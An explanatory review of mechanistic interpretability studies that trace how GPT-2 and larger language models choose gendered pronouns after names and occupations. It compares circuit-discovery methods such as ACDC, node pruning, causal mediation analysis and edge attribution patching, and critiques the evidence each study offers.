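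Conmy and colleagues infer that MLPs 3 and 5 identify the name's gender, because several of the circuit's edges meet there. This is weak evidence, since an MLP with many connections might do something more general, such as marking the token as a person's name. Patching attention heads could test the inference for MLP 5. L4H3 runs before MLP 5, so only L6H0 can carry MLP 5's output to "is". If MLP 5 contributes much to identifying gender, patching L6H0 should impair the pronoun prediction more than patching L4H3.

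Information about the name passes through "is" on its way to the last position, although it could go there directly. In GT, heads at the last position read the start year from the start year's own position, and the last position in a GP prompt could read "Dave" in the same way. GPT-2 small doesn't use later text at any position, so what it computes at "is" depends only on "So Dave is", which doesn't indicate that a question tag will follow. The model must therefore move information about the name to the verb before there is any sign that it will need a pronoun, which suggests that it does so in many other sentences too.

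MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming connections than any other node in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues note that simpler tools such as saliency maps, which score how much each input word affects the output, couldn't have revealed this. They also call it early evidence of a "summarization motif", in which a model collects information at an intermediate position, where later components read it.

They found that MLPs also matter more, relative to heads, in GP than in IOI. A plausible reason is that an IOI prompt already contains its answer, such as "Mary", so heads can copy it. The GP prompt contains "Dave" but not "he", so some component has to convert the name into the pronoun.

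### How well the evidence supports the route

Mathwin and Corlouer checked where the five heads attend when GPT-2 small runs without patching. L0H4 attends from the name to itself, so it processes the name in place. L4H3 and L6H0 attend back to the name, and L9H7 and L10H9 attend to "is". These patterns all fit the route. They also path-patched some intermediate nodes, which further supported the step through "is".

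Attention shows where a head gets its information, but not whether the information is about gender. A more direct test would be to run the prompt about Dave but replace the activations at "is" with those from "So Amy is". If the model then predicted "she" as confidently as it does for Amy, nearly all the information about gender would have to pass through "is". If "he" were still more likely, there would have to be another route, perhaps one that ACDC removed because the first route compensated for its removal.

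Accounts also differ on how the last position uses "is". Mathwin and Corlouer surprised a hackathon judge by claiming that the connection from "is" to "'t" works through keys, which determine how strongly a head attends to a position. Conmy and colleagues describe a connection through values, which determine what the head takes from that position. Both could be right if L9H7 and L10H9 attend more to "is" when the subject is a name of either gender, and then pick up the gender through the values. In that case, the importance of the keys would depend on the corrupted prompt, where "That person" replaces the name. The disagreement may also come from a mistake, because Mathwin and Corlouer's team corrected an error in its information-flow graphs after receiving the judges' comments.

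The project has other limits, mostly because the team had to work quickly. Alignment Jam (2023), which organised the hackathon, gave participants 48 hours and received 15 entries. Other entrants gave the scores, so the project's high rating for mechanistic interpretability is not the same as peer review. The set of prompts was small, and the "That person" baseline does not separate finding a name from identifying its gender, so some of the heads on the route may only find the name.

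The KL divergence can add to this problem because it covers the whole vocabulary. ACDC may keep an edge that raises the probabilities of "he" and "she" equally and lowers that of "it". Conmy and colleagues don't specify the measure for their GP run, but the KL divergence was their default. If they used it, parts of the circuit might help the model predict a pronoun without affecting whether it chooses "he" or "she".

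Mathwin and Corlouer reported that one circuit kept about 65% of the full model's performance while using 5% of its head-position pairs, which count each head once per word position. The same judge thought the 5% figure made the circuit look sparser than it was, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter to the task. If only three of the ten positions matter, for example, a circuit with 5% of all the pairs would have about 17% of the pairs at those three. The project also found a smaller circuit that scored higher than the full model, probably because ACDC had removed components that normally make the expected pronoun less likely.

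### Pruning components instead of edges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, test the same task by removing whole components and individual neurons. They give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 and set its output to

m × (normal activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation).

They then train all the masks together, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The training favours masks that keep the predictions close to the full model's, put the expected pronoun's logit well above the other pronoun's, and remove as many components as possible. Finally, they round each mask to 0 or 1. Removing an entire MLP also removes all its neurons.

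In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuit favoured the expected pronoun in 98.4% of test prompts. It kept 32 of the 144 heads and three of the 12 MLPs, with about 9% of all MLP neurons. The researchers also ran GP on three larger models. The table shows which layers kept any heads or an MLP.

| Model | Number of layers | Heads kept | Layers with heads | Layers with an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 32 of 144 | 0, 3–11 | 0, 3, 7 |
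| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | 32 of 512 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11 | 0–2, 8–11, 13–15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 64 of 1,200 | 1, 9, 13–15, 17–27, 30, 36, 44 | 0–5, 22, 30–33, 35–43, 45 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 56 of 1,024 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 13, 16, 18, 23 | 0–6, 13–17, 20, 21, 23, 24, 29–31 |

These layers come from Haider and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts. Their written summaries sometimes contradict those counts. For Llama 3.2-1B, for instance, a summary mentions attention in layer 14, where the count is zero. The overall percentages they report for that model agree with the counts.

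The GPT-2 small circuit only partly matches the 2023 route. It has at least one head in each of the five layers that contain the route's heads (0, 4, 6, 9 and 10). But it has heads in ten of the 12 layers, and if the two empty layers were picked at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that neither was among those five. Haider and colleagues report how many heads remain in each layer of the GP circuit, not which ones, so L4H3 or L10H9 could be missing.

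The MLPs provide better evidence. The three that remain, including MLP 7, are all among the six that Conmy and colleagues mention by number. However, node pruning uses one mask for a component throughout the sentence, so it can't show whether MLP 7 has its effect at "is". It also removes MLPs 10 and 11, which had the largest direct effects on the output when measured in 2023.

One explanation is that training found components that can do the task but aren't the ones the model normally uses. The heads that remain in layers 8 to 11 may favour the pronoun strongly enough to make up for the missing MLPs. Haider and colleagues use corrupted activations partly to prevent such new solutions, since these activations push towards a different answer. But the training also rewards a large difference between the pronouns' logits, so it may leave out MLPs that the model uses if a smaller circuit scores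 well. The methods also differ in their corrupted prompts. Haider and colleagues give reversing gender as an example, whereas the 2023 search used prompts without a name.

The pruned circuits for the larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and GPT-2 XL, have several MLPs near the end, as the 2023 route does, while the pruned circuit for GPT-2 small has none after layer 7. Both larger circuits also have MLPs in the first layers and mostly attention in the middle. In Llama 3.2-1B, no heads remain after layer 11, so the information about the name must have reached the last position by then, and only MLPs can process it further. Haider and colleagues suggest that in GPT-2 XL, heads in the middle layers extract the relevant information and late MLPs then determine the pronoun. Layer numbers don't correspond between models, so these similarities don't identify a counterpart of L4H3 or MLP 7 in Llama.

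Conmy and colleagues' finding that MLPs matter more in GP than in IOI may also not hold for other search methods. In GPT-2 small, node pruning kept six MLPs for IOI and three for GP, and about three times as many MLP neurons for IOI, while the number of heads was nearly the same (34 and 32). The node-pruning researchers chose the pruning strength separately for each task, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

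It isn't clear how stable the GP circuit is. In a separate experiment, Haider and colleagues report a node-pruned GP circuit with 93.4% accuracy and an average logit difference of 3.0, compared with 98.4% and 4.7 for their main GP circuit. They repeated the search from five random starting points and got consistent circuits, but only for IOI in Llama 3.2-1B.

### "Herself" after "Katherine"

The other pruning method is DiscoGP, in which "GP" stands for graph pruning. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* with experiments on GPT-2 small. They didn't test the gendered-pronoun task, but they tested a related one from BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. After "Katherine can't help", the model should prefer "herself" to "himself". The pronoun has to agree with the subject of its sentence, as it does in a question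 tag.

DiscoGP trains masks for individual parameters as well as for edges, and sets everything it removes to zero. It looks for a small circuit that can do the task, while ensuring that the rest of the model can't. Yu and colleagues report the results for gender together with other kinds of agreement. The circuits were 98.0% accurate with about 3% of the parameters and 3% of the edges. Without the circuits, accuracy fell to 26%, below the 50% expected from guessing. ACDC circuits with about as many edges reached 85.2% when Yu and colleagues set the rest of the model to zero.

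Yu and colleagues conclude that activation patching is too lenient a test because an edge can still carry much of the relevant information after patching. On the agreement tasks, replacing the original subject with one that calls for a different pronoun barely changed the information passing along an edge. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.907, compared with 0.582 for an unrelated sentence.

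But replacing "Katherine" with "He" should preserve most information other than gender, so high similarity doesn't show that the original gender is preserved. Zeroing also does damage unrelated to gender, so ACDC's accuracy may be lower partly because its circuits weren't selected to perform well under zeroing.

Yu and colleagues tested whether similar tasks use similar circuits by comparing the gender circuit with one for number, which chooses between "herself" and "themselves" after "Susan revealed". The two shared 18.3% of their combined edges, slightly more than the 14.9% that the gender circuit shared with one for agreement between determiners and nouns. The gender and number circuits reportedly shared under 1% of their parameters, so Yu and colleagues suggested that edges guide the task while parameters store the information it needs. But this suggestion needs better evidence, because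 the published counts and percentages for shared parameters imply contradictory sizes for the three circuits.

Yu and colleagues don't list the layers or heads in the gender circuit, so it can't be compared with L4H3 or the step through "is". Haider and colleagues later ran DiscoGP on the GP prompts, again in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit kept 124 of the 144 heads and every MLP. Its accuracy was 95.2%, but its KL divergence from the full model was 5.09, compared with 0.337 for node pruning. A circuit with so many heads would probably overlap with any proposed route, so it provides little evidence about the route proposed in 2023.

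## How an occupation leads to "he" or "she"

The word "nurse" doesn't determine a pronoun the way the names "Dave" and "Katherine" conventionally do. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), published three years before the hackathon project on names, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that make "she" likely after "The nurse said that".

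Vig and colleagues took their method, causal mediation analysis, from statistics. A standard example there is a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the illness, the drug has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. In the study, the drug corresponds to a change of wording, the aspirin to a component of the model, and recovery to the choice of pronoun.

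### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues measure the outcome as a ratio,

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun).

In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" 22.4%, so y, the ratio of "he" to "she", is 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", "he" rises to 31.5%, "she" falls to 2.4%, and y becomes 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For an occupation with a male stereotype, they use "woman" as the replacement and make the probability of "she" the numerator.

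Two further runs show how much of this change passes through a particular component:

- For the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" but give the component the activation it would have had with "man". This is activation patching under another name.
- For the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the component at the activation it had with "nurse".

They divide each new ratio by the original 0.14 and subtract 1, as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching a component doubles the ratio for "nurse" to 0.28, and that keeping the component at its value for "nurse" halves the ratio for "man" to 6.55. The indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is about 46. Their sum is only about half of the total effect, because this component multiplies the ratio instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

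As with *EAP-GP*'s corrupted prompt, part of the change comes from the definition of "man", not from a stereotype. The logit for "she" is about 2.0 higher than the logit for "he" after "nurse" and about 2.6 lower after "man", so a model with no preference after "nurse" would still show more than half of the shift.

Ratios also exaggerate large shifts. If the logit difference moves by d, the total effect is eᵈ − 1, which is about 6 for a shift of 2, 54 for 4 and 402 for 6. A few prompts with large shifts can therefore dominate an average.

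### What carries the effect in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested neurons on 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 templates with 169 occupations. By "neuron" they mean one of the 768 numbers that represent a word at a given layer, not one of the 3,072 units inside an MLP. They changed these numbers only at the position of the occupation.

The effects were strongest in the word embeddings and the first layer, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. That would be about 400 of 9,984 neurons, counting the embeddings and 12 layers.

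Some of this result follows from the set-up. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" turns one prompt into the other, so it must produce the full effect. By the last layers, attention heads have already had many chances to move information from "nurse" to the end of the prompt, so changing "nurse" there comes too late. It is more informative that changing a small part of the representation is enough, though this doesn't show how the information reaches the last position.

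*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, also tested whether the neurons work together. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. The researchers conclude that neurons amplify one another. But the effect is measured as a change in a ratio, and such changes multiply even when components act independently on the logits. Ten components that each doubled the ratio would have separate effects adding up to 10 and a joint effect of 1,023. The researchers report that their results are robust to the choice of measure, but the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 doesn't show how much of the amplification comes from interaction between neurons.

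The researchers tested attention heads on a different kind of sentence, mostly from Winobias, a collection for detecting gender bias in how models resolve pronouns. An example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that prefers to continue with "was caring" has presumably taken "she" to mean the nurse, and one that prefers "was screaming" has presumably taken it to mean the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

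Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. L5H10 attends to the person who fits the stereotype, L5H8 to the words after that person, and L4H6 to the other person. L4H3 and L6H0, which are on the route from name to pronoun, are also among the ten heads with the largest individual effects. However, the test sentences already contain the pronoun, so these heads help the model interpret "she". The model may use a different process to choose "she" after "The nurse said that".

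Attention heads appeared to act mostly independently, unlike neurons. This difference may also be partly due to the measure, because the total effect on Winobias was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and the combined effect of small proportional changes is close to their sum. For example, two increases of 10% produce a joint increase of 21%.

### Model size and the choice of prompts

Vig and colleagues compared several sizes of GPT-2. In the table below, "Professions" is the set of prompts such as "The nurse said that", and Winogender is another collection of sentences with pronouns and occupations.

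| Model | Layers | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The untrained model shows almost no effect, so the associations come from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models absorb more bias. The Winobias column partly supports this, but larger models may also be better at identifying whom "she" refers to. Changing the pronoun would then affect their output more even if their stereotypes were no stronger. The Professions column shows no steady rise, and the jump in GPT-2 XL is less dramatic than it looks, because doubling the effect would take only about 0.7 more in logit difference if every prompt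 shifted equally.

The effects on the Professions prompts follow human opinion to some extent. The logarithms of the effects correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with crowdsourced ratings of how strongly people associate each profession with one gender.

Vig and colleagues also report much larger effects for female-stereotyped professions than for male-stereotyped ones, 129 against 15 in GPT-2 small, and suggest that female stereotypes are stronger. But the headings in their results may be swapped. In all five trained models, the overall average lies between 81% and 85% of the way from the "male" figure to the "female" one. This would imply that more than four fifths of the professions are female-stereotyped, but their published lists contain 130 male professions and 29 female ones. Larger effects for male professions would also be easier to explain if GPT-2 favours "he" by default. Replacing "senator"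 with "woman" would then reverse a strong preference, whereas "he" might already be fairly likely after "clerk".

The wording of the template also affects how strongly a model prefers one pronoun. With "woman" as the subject, "she" was 2.5 times as likely as "he" in one of the 17 templates and 45.1 times as likely in another. Since the template can change the ratio this much even for a word that is female by definition, a weak preference after a single occupation prompt is poor evidence that a model has no stereotype about the occupation.

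Measuring only "he" and "she" also treats gender as binary. Vig and colleagues tried to address this by replacing the occupation with "person" and measuring the probability of "they". The total effect was 7.5 in GPT-2 small. Only about 30 of the 100 neurons with the largest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, so the effects weren't concentrated there as they had been for "he" and "she". The result is hard to interpret because "they" can also be plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", it may refer to the accountant's clients.

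Vig and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for other languages either. In German, for instance, the noun for an occupation usually marks gender, so a direct translation of "The nurse said that" would often reveal the pronoun.

### Three searches for the heads

Vig and colleagues' neuron experiments show that an occupation's representation contains gender information, but they don't identify which heads move it to the last position. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) looked for those heads in GPT-2 small. They used the same 17 templates with 299 professions, and again took replacement activations from prompts about a man or a woman.

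They compared three methods:

1. In causal mediation analysis, they replaced the output of one head at a time and kept the ten heads with the largest indirect effects.
2. With ACDC, they used a threshold of 0.01 on the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities. The resulting circuit included MLPs and embeddings as well as heads.
3. With DiffMask+, their own method, they trained a mask over all 144 heads at once and kept the ten with the highest values.

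The ten heads with the largest individual effects may not be the best set of ten, because some may supply the same information. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so DiffMask+ trains a mask that mixes each head's original and replacement outputs. Haider and colleagues' node pruning works in much the same way, but in DiffMask+ a mask value of 1 means full replacement.

If p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and p̃ the distribution with the mask in place, training looks for masks that minimise

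p̃(stereotypical) / p̃(anti-stereotypical) + λ(N − 10) + D(p‖p̃).

The first term rewards changing the pronoun. N is the expected number of heads with a mask above zero, and training adjusts the weight λ to bring N down to about ten. The last term, the KL divergence, penalises changes to the rest of the model's predictions.

Each method selected ten heads, and five of these were the same across all three methods. Three random sets of ten would share only about 0.05 heads on average, so the overlap is far greater than expected by chance. However, the three results are not independent, because the methods used the same prompts and the same replacements. Four of the DiffMask+ heads appeared in neither of the other sets, perhaps because only DiffMask+ tries to keep the rest of the output unchanged.

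Most of the selected heads are in the last four layers, whereas the heads from the Winobias experiment are mostly in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the different sentences, but the interventions also differed. Vig and colleagues changed only the attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs, and did so only at the last position. They therefore couldn't have found a head that first moves gender information to an intermediate word, as L4H3 and L6H0 do at "is" in the pronoun task with names.

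### What happens after fine-tuning those heads

To see whether the selected heads could help reduce bias, Chintam and colleagues trained them further on a set of 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In other versions, they trained the whole model, all the attention layers, the last four attention layers, the full ACDC circuit, or ten random heads that none of the methods had selected. They ran each version with five random seeds.

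The three bias scores in the table give the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical option, so 0.50 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs covers gender stereotypes beyond occupations. Perplexity here measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia text, and BLiMP measures how often it prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

| Parts trained | Perplexity | BLiMP | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
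|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| All attention layers | 28.22 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Full ACDC circuit | 32.89 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| ACDC heads | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
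| Mediation heads | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| DiffMask+ heads | 27.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The best evidence for the selected heads comes from CrowS-Pairs, where training the DiffMask+ heads lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.55 and training random heads didn't lower it. But on WinoBias, the random heads did slightly better than any of the selected sets, and training the whole model or the last four attention layers helped most. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks test different forms of bias, which the model may represent in different components. A method can therefore succeed on one benchmark but leave most of the bias in another.

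The Professions score improved only from 0.84 to between 0.81 and 0.82 with the selected heads, so the model remained strongly stereotypical even on the prompts that the researchers had used to select those heads. The score may also reflect a general preference for "he" rather than stereotypes about occupations. In Vig and colleagues' smaller list, male-stereotyped professions make up about 82% of those with a stereotype. A model that gave "he" a higher probability than "she" after every occupation would score about 0.82 on that list without distinguishing between occupations. If the longer list is similarly unbalanced, a lower score could mean that training on balanced pronouns only weakened this general preference.

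Perplexity rose by about 17% when Chintam and colleagues trained only the selected heads, although they describe the harm to language modelling as minimal. Training the whole model raised it by 44%. Training random heads raised perplexity about as much as training the selected ones, so the advantage over training the whole model seems to come from changing fewer parameters, not from choosing the right heads. Grammatical gender agreement, as in "Katherine can't help herself", stayed at 95% or 96%, which suggests that the training didn't damage the model's knowledge of conventional gender.

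The results for the ACDC heads and the mediation heads are identical in every column, even though the reported overlaps imply that the sets differ by at least one head. Different sets would be unlikely to give exactly the same averages over five seeds, so one row may be a copy of the other.

Even a clear success would have shown only that changing these heads can change the output. The stereotype could still be present at the position of "nurse", with the trained heads passing on less of it. Training could also have taught the heads to cancel a bias that other components produce. Chintam and colleagues cite research on factual knowledge in which the location a causal method gave for a fact didn't predict where an edit would work. A failed edit wouldn't settle the mechanism either, because the training sentences might have been unsuitable.

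A stricter control would help with part of this problem. The random heads could come from any layer, while the selected heads are mostly in late layers. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the last four layers would show whether the searches had identified important heads or just the right part of the model.

### When the text gives the pronoun

A stereotype can affect the model's prediction after an occupation prompt without causing a mistake. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied prompts where a stereotype can lead to a clear error. One begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day", and the next sentence refers to a customer as "she". The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician, who has completed a repair.

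The correct answer is "they". A model that repeats the most recent pronoun will choose "she", and one that follows the stereotype about technicians will choose "he". Earlier research that Trinley and colleagues cite found that adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no errors on the task.

Trinley and colleagues worked with ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. These have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, so even the smallest is about eight times the size of GPT-2 small. To look for the three mechanisms inside six of them, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which works on a model's activations at one layer:

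1. Run the model on two prompts that call for different pronouns.
2. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates.
3. Copy some of the coordinates from one prompt into the other, and rotate back.
4. Check whether the model now gives the pronoun that the proposed mechanism predicts.

Training determines the rotation and the number of coordinates to copy. For instance, if one direction in the activations represents the stereotype, copying the coordinate along that direction from a prompt about a nurse to one about a technician should shift the model's answer from "he" to "she".

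At the best layer for each mechanism, the swaps produced the predicted pronoun in 62% to 100% of cases for correct binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for the stereotype. Guessing among the three pronouns would give about 33%. The smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, had the lowest stereotype result.

The researchers describe these as three separable mechanisms, but their cross-checks support this only for recency. Rotations trained for recency did well on different prompts from the other two. Rotations trained for the stereotype and for correct binding tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts. On the prompts meant to isolate the stereotype, the stereotype rotation did best in only three of the six models.

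To estimate how much each mechanism contributes, they fitted a simple formula to the behaviour of all ten models. If g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and the stereotype predict, the score for pronoun a is

w_G·1{a = g} + w_R[r]·1{a = r} + w_S[s]·1{a = s},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 with the models' actual distributions over the three pronouns, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trinley and colleagues summarise this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour, though it measures similar probabilities, not the share of answers that the formula gets right.

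High similarity is also easy to reach here, since a formula containing only the stereotype scored between 0.870 and 0.991. Leaving out correct binding made little difference and sometimes improved the fit, which the researchers take as evidence that models rely mostly on recency and stereotypes. But the formula has only one weight for correct binding (w_G), while recency (w_R) and the stereotype (w_S) each have a separate weight for each pronoun. Those extra weights could reflect a general preference for "he", for example, and make recency and the stereotype look more important than they are.

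Trinley and colleagues also looked for heads that retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun. In OLMo-2-1B, disabling 11 such heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the chosen heads had no more effect than disabling random ones. They suggest that correct binding and the stereotype both rely on these heads. In their published example, though, the technician's stated pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotypical one, so the heads could be retrieving either.

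### Removing a stereotype without removing gender

*GKnow* mainly studies the overlap between stereotypes and correct pronouns. It compares stereotypical prompts about nurses with factual ones about women, sisters and people called Mary. It counts names as factual gender, though it acknowledges that a name can mislead. To find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, it uses EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients instead of patching every edge. For each type of prompt, it keeps the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

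In Llama, the circuit for choosing a pronoun after a stereotyped subject recovered 97% of the model's behaviour on names, and the circuit for names recovered 71% on stereotyped subjects. The stereotype circuit may have transferred better because it is larger. The two circuits shared 60% of their combined components but only 40% of their combined edges. Such circuits may not be very stable. Trinley and colleagues report that Bashir, Chandna and Sen's *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a related method and found bias circuits highly unstable.

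*GKnow* then tests whether removing neurons can reduce bias without harming factual knowledge. The researchers set to zero the activations of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most when the model inferred someone's gender from a stereotype. The table shows the average probability of each type of answer before and after this change. For stereotypical prompts, the expected answer is the one that fits the stereotype.

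| Model | Prompts | Expected answer | Opposite gender | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Stereotypical | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
| Llama | Factual | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |
| Olmo | Stereotypical | 63.7% → 56.3% | 26.6% → 31.1% | 9.7% → 12.6% |
| Olmo | Factual | 90.1% → 82.8% | 8.0% → 13.5% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

Removing the neurons made both models less likely to give the stereotypical answer, which a benchmark with only stereotypical prompts would count as an improvement. But it also made them less likely to match "woman" with "she" or "female" on the factual prompts. In Olmo, the probability of the expected answer fell by about seven points on both types of prompt, so the removal didn't affect stereotypes any more than factual gender. In Llama, the drop was larger for stereotypes, but most of the lost probability went to neutral answers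 such as "they" and "person", which a score based only on "he" and "she" would not measure.

Chintam and colleagues' fine-tuning preserved gender agreement in GPT-2 small, so reducing a stereotype may not always damage factual gender. But their edit changed the model less than setting neurons to zero, and it also affected the stereotypes less. Testing both methods on the same model with "nurse" and "woman" prompts would show whether fine-tuning is better at separating stereotypes from factual gender or only changes both less.

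## What different search methods find, and what the tasks share

The searches for the GP circuit in GPT-2 small gave different results for its late MLPs, but they also used different corrupted prompts, so either the methods or the prompts could explain the difference. Methods are easier to compare when researchers run them on the same prompts. GT is especially useful for this because Hanna and colleagues had already found a circuit by hand, so researchers can check the results of automatic searches against it.

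### How much of the manual circuit ACDC finds

In one run on GT, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues report that all 68 belong to the circuit Hanna and colleagues found by hand, and that ACDC found all five of that circuit's component types. The version of the manual circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them. They think that circuits found by hand probably contain some edges that don't matter and lack others that do, so a difference between ACDC's result and the manual circuit isn't necessarily an error in ACDC's result.

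Because ACDC's threshold sets the size of the circuit, Conmy and colleagues tested the method at many thresholds and recorded two rates: the share of the manual circuit's edges that ACDC kept, and the share of all other edges that it kept by mistake. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect method. They tested adapted versions of two older pruning methods in the same way. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask over the model's components, while Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by gradients.

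The table gives the areas for GT. The searches differed in what replaced the removed activations and in the measure used to decide what to remove.

| Replacement | Measure | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Corrupted prompt | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |

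ACDC did best with its default settings, the corrupted prompt and KL divergence, but came last when it used the probability difference. Subnetwork Probing's results hardly depended on the measure, but they were very poor when activations were replaced with zeros. A low value doesn't necessarily mean that a method was worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curves pessimistically between the circuits they had obtained. A method that produces only very small and very large circuits therefore gets a small area under its curve.

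High values can also mislead, because the manual circuit is a small part of the model. Keeping 1% of the other edges by mistake would add about 330 edges, more than the manual circuit contains.

Across all their tasks, Conmy and colleagues found that the methods were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. The clearest example comes from two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are known because they were compiled from known programs. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the greater-than task, ACDC did worse with zeros. Researchers therefore can't assume that the replacement that worked on greater-than will also work on a task whose circuit is unknown.

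### Estimating an edge's effect from gradients

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all edges at once. It needs one run on the normal prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass to compute gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the task's score would change if a component's input changed slightly.

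Zhang and colleagues give the estimate for the edge from component u to component v as

s(u → v) = (a′ − a) · g,

where a is u's output on the normal prompt, a′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to v's input, measured on the normal prompt. The first factor is how far patching would move the signal on this edge, and the second is how sensitive the score is to that movement.

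This assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from a to a′, which isn't true of probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the signal is a single number x, which is 4 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Patching would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.50, a change of −0.48. But at x = 4 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.018, so EAP estimates the change as −4 × 0.018, or about −0.07. EAP could easily discard an important edge because of this underestimate.

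*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this with EAP-IG, where "IG" stands for "integrated gradients". EAP-IG averages several gradients, measured at steps along a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, instead of using just one. In the invented example, averaging the slopes at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives an estimate of −0.36, and using a hundred steps gives −0.48. The number of passes through the model grows with the number of steps, but still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

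The problem probably matters more for GT than for GP. The GT score is a sum of probabilities, so it can barely rise once the valid years have nearly all the probability. The GP score is a difference between two logits and has no such ceiling, although computations earlier in the model can still saturate.

One variant of EAP-IG uses the KL divergence as its score, so it can be used on tasks without a single pair of right and wrong answers. But the KL divergence treats every change in the predictions as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues note that this variant can therefore leave out components that lower the right answer's score, even when the model relies on them.

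EAP is much faster than ACDC, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the task. Bhaskar and colleagues timed both on 200 IOI examples. ACDC took over five hours and EAP took 21 seconds, but EAP's circuit was much further from the full model, with a KL divergence of 3.47 compared with 0.92. On GT, EAP's very small circuits performed better than ACDC's, and still had a respectable probability difference with 99.5% of the edges removed, leaving about 165 edges.

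For the gender tasks, the best comparison comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and patched the top K. Their recovery score is

r(K) = (score with top K patched − score with all heads patched) / (score with none patched − score with all heads patched).
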